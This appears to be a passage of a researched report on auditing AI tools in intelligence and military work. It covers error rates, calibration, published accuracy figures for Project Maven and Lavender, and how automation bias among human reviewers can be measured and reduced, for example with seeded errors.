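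Misses are far harder to audit than false alarms. Image analysts can look at all 585 flags in a few days. But the ten missed launchers are among 9,415 unflagged objects, and a random check of 300 of those objects would find no launchers about 72% of the time. To measure misses in practice, analysts can search every image in a test set by hand and also sample extra objects that scored just below the detector's threshold.

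### Checking stated probabilities

Many of the most important statements in a report are probabilities, and a single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If the analyst gives the brigade a 70% chance of moving and it stays put, she may still have judged well. But many of her judgements together can be compared with what happened. She is well calibrated if the things she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

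The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes the gap between each stated probability and the outcome, squares it and averages the results. An event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. In its common yes-or-no form, a perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose a model gives ten events a 70% chance each:

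- if seven happen, the score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10, or 0.21
- if five happen, it is (5 × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7²) ÷ 10, or 0.29, worse than answering 50% every time.

If a model gives each of ten events a 70% chance and only five happen, that is too little evidence to conclude that the model is poorly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time. Easy questions also make a model's score look better. For a fair comparison, the model and the analysts should answer the same questions on the same day.

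Human analysts have set a fairly high standard. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel and Alan Barnes, a former Canadian intelligence official, published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were well calibrated, and the analysts erred mostly by being underconfident. No intelligence agency seems to have published a comparable study of a language model.

This kind of audit is harder when analysts state probabilities in words. "Likely" covers 55 to 80% in ICD 203, so an analyst whose "likely" events happen 56% of the time and one whose "likely" events happen 79% of the time both pass. It helps if analysts record a number in the file, even when the minister sees only the word. Detector scores need auditing too. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the object is a launcher, so the owner has to collect objects that scored about 0.9 and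 count how many were launchers.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Judges can compare a claim with its source straight away. Whether the source was right may take years to emerge, if it ever does.

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies AI to surveillance imagery, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and has never released the results of a second review.

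An auditor would struggle to score that detection. The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the disastrous error was the belief that the vehicle was hostile, and the public record doesn't show how much the software contributed to that belief. Seven years later, there is still no official finding that outsiders could use as the correct answer.

Sometimes the judges can't settle a claim because a source has disappeared or they aren't cleared to read it. Suppose this happens with 20 of the 300 claims. The error rate is 2% if all 20 were correct and 8.7% (26 in 300) if all 20 were wrong. The owner should report both figures. Dropping the 20 from the count would remove the claims that are hardest to verify, which may well be wrong more often than the rest.

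A warning can also change the outcome it predicted. If the minister moves her forces and the neighbour then cancels its deployment, the forecast will look false in the audit although it may have been right. The auditors should mark such cases separately.

Secrecy keeps samples small. A closely held programme may produce only 40 claims a year, and even if the judges check them all and find nothing wrong, the error rate for future work could still be as high as 7%. Pooling several programmes would help, but it requires a judge with access to all of them, which few people have. Secrecy also usually prevents the agency from sending the test set to the vendor, so the engineers best placed to fix an error may never see it.

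Some records are erased before anyone can audit them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a 2026 book on Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, mentions that when the team tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, it found that the hard drives on the navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Without the original recordings, nobody can count the submarines a detector missed.

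An adversary looks for the conditions in which the system fails. A detector might find 90% of launchers in last year's images but far fewer once the brigade buys better camouflage nets. Decoys are a worse problem, because an average error rate of 2% is not reassuring if nearly every error concerns the one unit that is trying to deceive the agency.

### Keeping the figures current

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time. It can occur because the launchers, the weather or the enemy's habits change while the model stays the same, or because the vendor updates the model. Like an accreditation, an audit result holds only for the conditions tested. The owner should repeat the audit whenever the model, its settings or the collection changes substantially.

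Two sets of test material are useful. The first is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which the owner runs through the old and new versions. Because both versions answer the same questions, the owner can detect differences between them by checking fewer claims than two separate samples would need. The owner has to keep this set out of the tuning data, or the model may learn the answers. The second is a fresh random sample of current work, taken every month or quarter because a fixed set gradually stops resembling what analysts ask.

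The owner should decide in advance what result will suspend the system. Suppose the limit is ten errors in a sample of 300. A system whose true error rate is still 2% would exceed the limit by chance in about 4% of samples. If the rate had doubled to 4%, the system would exceed the limit in about two-thirds of samples. A doubling would therefore go undetected fairly often in a single month, but would probably be detected within two or three.

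ODNI requires something close to this in ICD 505, along with periodic audits of each system. Agencies must tell users how to give feedback on a system's performance and deal with performance that falls outside what they expected. An agency can hardly identify unexpected performance unless it has written down an expected error rate. But the directive exempts tests run only to decide whether to buy a product, so it does not require agencies to keep those first results as a baseline.

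The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models makes repeated testing more important. War on the Rocks reports that the strategy behind the target also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing rules not set by statute. The article supports removing old barriers but argues that testing once and deploying indefinitely no longer works for models that perform many tasks and keep changing. Earlier, the *2024 Annual Report* from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation said that dedicated operational tests alone can't adequately cover the complexity of software and AI models.

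A basic audit fits into 30 days, so an agency can't reasonably use the deadline as an excuse for skipping it. Judging 300 claims twice, at five minutes per judgment, takes 50 hours of staff time. The audit won't show how the model behaves in new situations.

### Published accuracy figures for Maven

Project Maven has more public performance measurements than almost any other military AI system, but they are still limited. All the figures below describe versions from before 2025 or have no clear date, so they are not estimates of the system's current performance.

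In December 2017, the Pentagon sent an algorithm to the Middle East to find objects in video from small drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that a week into combat trials the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, however, special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. The review says that later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

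The two figures may not conflict. Suppose 10% of the objects in the video are real targets, and the algorithm correctly classifies 80% of the targets and 80% of the other objects. Out of 1,000 objects, it flags 80 targets and 180 others, so it is "80% accurate" even though 69% of its detections are wrong. The figures could also come from different weeks or different algorithms. Neither account gives the number of objects or identifies who decided what was correct, so outsiders can't tell whether the figures conflict.

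The war in Ukraine was a harder test for Maven. The Kyiv Independent cites a New York Times account of mixed results there and Bloomberg's assessment that the technology was improving but still had a long way to go. In a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. The comparison is useful because it includes the human error rate, about one in six. But it doesn't show how quickly each worked, or whether soldiers did better with Maven than without it.

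According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres by 20 kilometres would produce 4,000 false detections. This figure doesn't include the number of correct detections, so it can't be converted into precision. But it may be more useful than a percentage to a commander deciding how many image analysts to assign.

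Most newer figures describe the system's scale. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, citing Manson, that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports from a conference that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026. No official error rate for the current system appears to be public. As an illustration, if even 2% of 5,000 daily targets contained a serious error, there would be 100 such targets a day.

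Some researchers have looked at operational outcomes instead. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, concludes that there is no evidence the AI reduced harm to civilians. The headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased when AI arrived, but this is a correlation, and the number of strikes and the rules governing them also affect how many civilians die. Outcomes are still worth measuring, because a better detector doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) likewise warned that technical measures may not directly track operational performance.

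Outside the Maven programme, the best-known figure is an error rate of about 10% that +972 Magazine reported in 2024 for Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants.

### Whether agencies run such tests

Inspectors have mostly examined whether the Pentagon has the staff, policies and data to test its AI. Their public findings contain almost no error rates but suggest that testing after deployment is patchy.

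For an October 2026 review, the Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project, including tools that identify targets or process surveillance. KJZZ reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Even so, an official who is building a targeting tool should know whether it will be continuously monitored after deployment. By April 2026, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

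An older part of the explanation is unfinished policy. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that two of the department's basic AI policy documents had still been drafts that June, which left the rest of the department unclear about what its central AI office was responsible for.

The test office, DOT&E, would be the natural source of independent figures. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports the right methods, including carefully designed experiments and rigorous statistics, and recommends surveying operators about their workload and frustration. But its lists of department-wide and Army programmes, which include trucks, radars and a payroll system, don't include Maven, though classified tests may exist. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, while the number of AI systems it has to cover is growing.

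Bad records can undermine an audit. The Pentagon's inspector general examined Advana, a platform that gathers data from 437 of the department's systems. According to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues*, the office in charge had not set up checks that incoming data were accurate and complete, and had connected 78 of 387 source systems without data-sharing agreements. The office rejected 10 of the inspector general's 12 recommendations, partly because it plans to rely less on such agreements. Advana holds largely administrative and financial data, but the Pentagon is restructuring it and creating a separate platform for warfighting and intelligence. If that platform loses records while importing them, auditors who draw their sample from it won't notice that they are missing.

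In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI, which belongs to the US intelligence community, had no research and development budget for AI, so its staff were largely unable to try out unproven tools. FedScoop's *FBI’s AI efforts face funding and workforce barriers, OIG finds* adds that the bureau was working with NIST to measure the accuracy of some face-recognition products. This is a sensible way for an agency without its own laboratory to get independent figures, at least for products that can leave a classified network. The inspector general also warned that commercial products might contain AI that the vendor hadn't disclosed. An agency can't audit a system it doesn't know it is using, so its contracts should require vendors to disclose any AI in a product and give notice before adding more.

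## Why reviewers over-trust machine output, and what helps them catch errors

An audit may show that 2% of the claims a model writes are wrong. The number of these errors that reach the defence minister depends on the people who check the drafts. People tend to check a machine less carefully the longer it has been right, which leads to automation bias.

Over-trusting machine output leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, such as an incorrect statement that a missile brigade "has orders to move". She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a launcher under camouflage nets.

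The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond to a computer aid's mistakes in a 1999 experiment. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid told students to do something that the gauges contradicted, they did it about 65% of the time, although the experimenters had told them the gauges were completely reliable.

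In the standard review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that over-reliance is mainly a matter of attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that working in a team doesn't remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, which would be a problem for an agency that relies mainly on reminding reviewers to check everything. Later research gives some reason to doubt the conclusion about training.

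### Why careful people check less

Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent when an automated task competes with other tasks for their attention. An analyst with 60 claims to check in two hours has to save time somewhere. Skipping the part that the machine usually gets right is a fairly sensible way to do so, and most days it does no harm.

Rare errors make over-trust worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People also miss rare things when no machine is helping them. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

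A better model can leave an agency with worse reports if reviewers check its output less carefully. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an old model got 5% of claims wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the errors, so 1% of claims went out wrong. A new model gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers relax and catch 40% of the errors, so 1.2% of claims go out wrong. An agency that measured only the model's error rate would report this as an improvement.

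Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that these explanations make the advice more credible than a bare alarm or score would be. A 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence in language models' answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. It is less certain that fluency makes professionals act on bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

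An official format has a similar effect, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

Reviewers are also under pressure to agree. A reviewer can approve a draft without explanation, but if she holds it up she has to say why, often to a manager who is waiting for it. If she turns out to be wrong, everyone will know she caused the delay, whereas if she passes a false claim, she shares the blame with the analyst, the editor and the vendor. Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Letting a machine's mistake through can therefore feel safer than overruling the machine.

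### AI advice on a security task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a security task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they had ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

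People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, those with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI switched most often, about 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least and about 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits. In an intelligence agency, the people most at risk may be those who have used a chatbot for a few months and found it helpful.

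Switching isn't always a mistake, though, because some of the advice was right. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, so it was reasonable for many of them to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only trials in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. The totals used to calculate those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with the study's statistical model are about 8% and 18%.

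The cadets also responded sensibly to how the adviser was described, switching in 8.5% of trials when told it was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Describing it as a machine rather than a person made almost no difference. The matched sample of the public switched about equally often whatever the description.

The study can't establish that military training explains the gap between the cadets and the public. Fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director contacted took part, the public had answered three years earlier, and the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft in practice (77% right, against 52% for the public). The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for that last difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training probably isn't representative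 of the military as a whole.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

No public experiment seems to have tested intelligence analysts with drafts from a language model. The closest evidence is about doctors, who also have to make judgements from incomplete information under time pressure.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias, deferring to a leading language model even when it was wrong. In a trial of this kind in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output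 critically.

Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
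|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study didn't use a real AI system, and its suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept. But even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A senior editor's approval of a machine-written draft is therefore weaker evidence that the draft is correct than her seniority suggests.

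The effect is also hard to find in some real workplaces. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and a classifier could tell the two sets apart little better than chance. The doctors evidently weren't systematically copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. But the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

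### When people reject good advice

People also ignore correct machine output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. So the physicians who had the model either didn't use much of its useful advice or didn't know how to get it.

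In the aircraft experiment, both the cadets and the public appeared to refuse correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted a refusal whenever someone kept their first answer after correct advice. They report counting only trials in which the advice contradicted that answer, but their total for the cadets, 516, is about the number of all the easier trials with AI advice. If that total includes trials in which the cadet and the adviser already agreed, then keeping a correct answer was counted as rejecting good advice. They also acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the adviser.

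People seem to trust algorithms less when the stakes are high. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of military decision-making that found strong evidence of aversion to algorithms, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were also less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

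In the best-known military example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In both accounts, the system's information was more accurate than the crew's judgement.

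People are most likely to accept a machine's output too readily when the machine is usually right, checking is hard, and they are busy or unsure of their own ability. They are more likely to wrongly reject its output when it gives many false alarms, when they have just seen it fail, or when they have already made up their minds. The same analyst can make both mistakes, ignoring a launcher detector because most of its flags are wrong while accepting a well-written summary too readily. Simply telling her to trust AI less would make her more likely to ignore the detector when it is right.

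### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly wasn't working. Britain's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and lacked communications that might have given them a wider picture, and that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

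On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the batteries were by then keeping their launchers on standby so that people would have to approve each shot. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently not intending to fire yet, but the battery was still in automatic mode and the missiles launched.

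Horowitz and Kahn call the accidents a complicated cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the practice of defaulting to automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that operators had been taught to trust the software, which made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind. But in the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. With so few real missiles among so many friendly flights, most alarms could easily be false, as with the launcher detector.

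It would be unfair to blame these deaths on careless operators. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. A reviewer who has a deadline and a machine's summary but no access to the original report is in a similar position, although she usually has more time.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

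In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the Israeli army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. The report was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army approved Lavender's use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike and described himself as a "stamp of approval".

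In the article, officers said that when they reviewed the machine's output, they often confirmed only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. That check would catch an error when the machine marked a woman, but it would miss most of the typical errors the officers described: men with the same name as a militant, relatives, police and civil defence workers, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there.

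The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the definitions in international law and Israeli directives. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, write that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

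Outsiders can't settle this without the review logs, which no one has published. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. If commanders knowingly accepted a 10% error rate, automation bias is the wrong name for what happened. The officers may have understood the system's limits and followed orders anyway. In that case, the commanders who set the threshold should answer for the errors, and better training for reviewers would have changed little.

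### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Seeing the machine's conclusion first affects how a reviewer reads the evidence. The simplest remedy is to have her write down her own view before she sees the machine's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the evidence that they reduce over-reliance. In one of the main experiments, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, about 200 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. People also liked those designs less, so analysts will probably not choose them if an agency lets them vote on the software.

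In the aircraft experiments, too, participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion with the image. This difference may partly explain why the cadets followed far less bad advice than the radiologists did. Answering first may also explain some of the cadets' rejections of good advice, because people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given.

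A reviewer can't write her own version of all 60 claims, but she can do it for the key judgement. Before opening the draft about the brigade, she reads the four or five most important reports and writes down how likely a move is and why. If she wrote 40% and the draft calls a move "likely", she and the analyst shouldn't automatically accept either estimate, but they can use the difference to decide where to look.

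### Opening sources and reading explanations

Software can also block approval until the reviewer has opened the cited page. This stops her from signing for a source she never saw, but doesn't ensure that she reads it. In process-control experiments that Dietrich Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, some participants followed wrong advice after looking at all the information that contradicted it. A better check requires her to do something with the source, such as highlighting the words that support the claim. If the claim is that the brigade "has orders" and the nearest words she can find are "should prepare", she will probably notice the difference. Highlighting takes longer than clicking, so it should be required only for the claims behind key judgements. No agency seems to have published a test of this method.

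The evidence on whether a model's explanations help reviewers is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. The study that Schneier reproduces found that explanations made people less averse to algorithms and more thoughtful about their recommendations.

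*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. A quoted sentence with a page number does that, because the reviewer can look it up in seconds. A paragraph on why a brigade's movements fit a pattern of escalation takes longer to check, so the reviewer may accept it without checking. The agency should therefore ask its model to quote the supporting text, and treat any further argument as a claim that also needs checking.

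### Showing uncertainty

The cadets responded to how well tested an adviser was, which suggests that professionals can use information about reliability if they get it. Wording also matters. In a 2024 experiment with about 400 people answering medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people agreed less with a fictional AI search engine, and answered more accurately, when it began some of its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

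The display itself may be wrong. Like a model checker's flags, marks on doubtful claims draw attention away from the rest, so they help only if most of the errors are among the marked claims. The model owner can check this against the audit, which already contains a sample of claims with known errors. If the marks are little better than random, it is better to show a plain statement from past audits, for example that this model drops a caveat in about one in 25 summaries when the source is hearsay. A reviewer can then look for the caveat.

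### Assigned dissent and rotation

Some services appoint a person to argue against the draft. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973. Israel was still surprised on 7 October 2023, which suggests that an organisation can listen to its official dissenter and carry on as before. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate. So a manager should first ask whether anyone already doubts the judgement, and appoint someone only if nobody does.

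An appointed dissenter should have time to run her own searches. If she argues only from the passages the model received, she will miss anything left out of them, such as the railway official's report on the annual exercise. If she takes counter-arguments from the model that wrote the draft, she should check them as carefully as the draft itself.

Rotating reviewers during a shift helps with fatigue. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular jumps of its hand, and their detection rate fell noticeably within the first half-hour. Under European aviation rules, airport screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch. Checking claims in a report is a different task, so the right interval is unknown, but three hours without a break is very likely too long. Moving reviewers to a new subject every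 few months carries a risk. A new reviewer won't have learned to trust the system on that subject, but she also won't know that the brigade goes to the coast every spring. It is safer to rotate who reviews whom within a team that knows the subject.

### Training and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey thought that training could not prevent automation bias. The results from the Pakistani doctors, who had 20 hours of instruction, seem to support this view, but those from the cadets suggest otherwise. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also mentions recent work in which doctors may have gained more from a language model when they also received AI-literacy training.

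The kind of training probably matters more than the amount. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated process plant, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some of them experience failures of the automated aid during practice. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail, though they still didn't check everything. An analyst could do a similar exercise in which she approves a convincing draft and then learns that it merged two sources. She is more likely to remember that than a slide about automation bias. Since models change often, she will need new exercises with the current model's typical mistakes.

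In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors than students who were not accountable for either. This gives some support to naming the people who answer for a report, but the finding does not cover reviewers who are accountable only for how many drafts they clear.

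### Practising without AI

Reviewers can catch errors only if they can still do the work themselves. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. A few months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so another change, such as in their workload, may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, skills can fade within months.

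*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes returning the task to the human at intervals, a remedy with good experimental support. The research aimed to keep people attentive while monitoring equipment rather than to preserve their skills, but regular practice should do some of both. An analyst who produces 40 reports a year could research and write four of them without AI. If each of those takes four hours longer, that adds 16 hours a year. The model owner can also audit these reports in the same way as machine-written ones to learn how often people make mistakes.

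New analysts need more practice without AI than experienced ones. Someone who has always edited machine summaries may never have learned how an informant's report differs from an intercept, or how a hedge gets lost when someone shortens a text. She has to learn these skills before practice can preserve them, so it makes sense for her to spend her first months working mainly from the raw reports.

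### Seeded errors

None of these measures shows the agency how many errors its reviewers catch. Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts a fictional image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether she caught it. The tests measure each screener's detection rate, and they also make threat images more common, so screeners keep expecting to see one.

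An agency can do the same with drafts. The software changes a few claims before review, for instance by turning "may" into "likely" or moving a date by ten days, and keeps a list of the changes. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 such seeded errors, and an audit shows that 2% of the model's claims are wrong, the share that gets through is:

> 2% × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8%

If 2% of claims are wrong before review and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 0.8% of all claims will still be wrong after review. A report with 60 claims will then contain about half an error on average. If the errors are independent, about 38% of such reports will contain at least one (1 − 0.992^60). The detection rate is also an estimate. If it is based on 60 errors caught out of 100, its 95% interval is about 50% to 69%, so between 0.6% and 1% of all claims would be wrong after review, before allowing for uncertainty in the 2%.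 If it were based on 12 caught out of 20, the interval would be 39% to 78%, too wide to compare one reviewer with another.

The calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose half of the seeds were wrong dates, of which reviewers caught 90%, and half were dropped caveats, of which they caught 30%, for an overall rate of 60%. If four-fifths of the model's real errors are dropped caveats, reviewers catch only 42% of the real errors (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%), and about 1.2% of claims are released with errors. The seeds should therefore be copies of mistakes that past audits found, in roughly the same proportions. Auditing released reports can also check the calculation. If 2% of released claims have errors when the calculation gives 0.8%, the seeds are too easy to find or the model has become worse.

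Some mistakes are hard to plant in live work. Removing a crucial report from the search results would test whether reviewers look for omissions, but they need the real results to do their job, so this is better as an exercise on an old case. Airport tests that project fake threats onto X-ray images also miss some kinds of failure. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Undercover tests involve body searches and procedures as well as X-ray images, so a screener can do well on projected images while the checkpoint as a whole does badly.

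A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the agency should also record how often she flags correct claims, particularly surprising ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and flags 2% of correct claims is probably more useful than one who catches 70% and wrongly flags 30%.

Seeding deliberately puts false statements into intelligence drafts, so it needs strict precautions. The software should restore the original text as soon as the reviewer finishes, block the release of any draft that still contains a seed, and keep seeded copies out of the retrieval collection. Urgent warnings should never contain seeds. Staff should know that the programme exists, but not which drafts contain seeds. If managers use the scores to discipline people, reviewers will look for seeds, which may have telltale patterns, and pay less attention to the report's argument.

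### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second catches 60% of those the first missed, together they catch 84%, and the share of claims that are wrong and still get through falls from 0.8% to 0.32%. As with two model checkers, the second reviewer rarely does that well, because the first has already found the easy errors.

Suppose half of the errors are wrong dates and half are dropped caveats, with the same detection rates of 90% and 30%. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses five wrong dates and 35 dropped caveats. A second reviewer with the same abilities, who doesn't know what the first one did, finds about 15 of those 40. That leaves 25 errors, so 0.5% of claims go out wrong rather than 0.32%.

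Now suppose the second reviewer can see the first reviewer's approval. She has good reason to think the draft is sound, so she reads faster. The first reviewer also reads faster, because he knows someone else will look at the draft after him. If he catches 50% of the errors and she catches 20% of the rest, 0.8% of claims go out wrong (2% × 0.5 × 0.8). That is the same rate as with one careful reviewer working alone, even though the agency has paid for two reviews and has two signatures on record.

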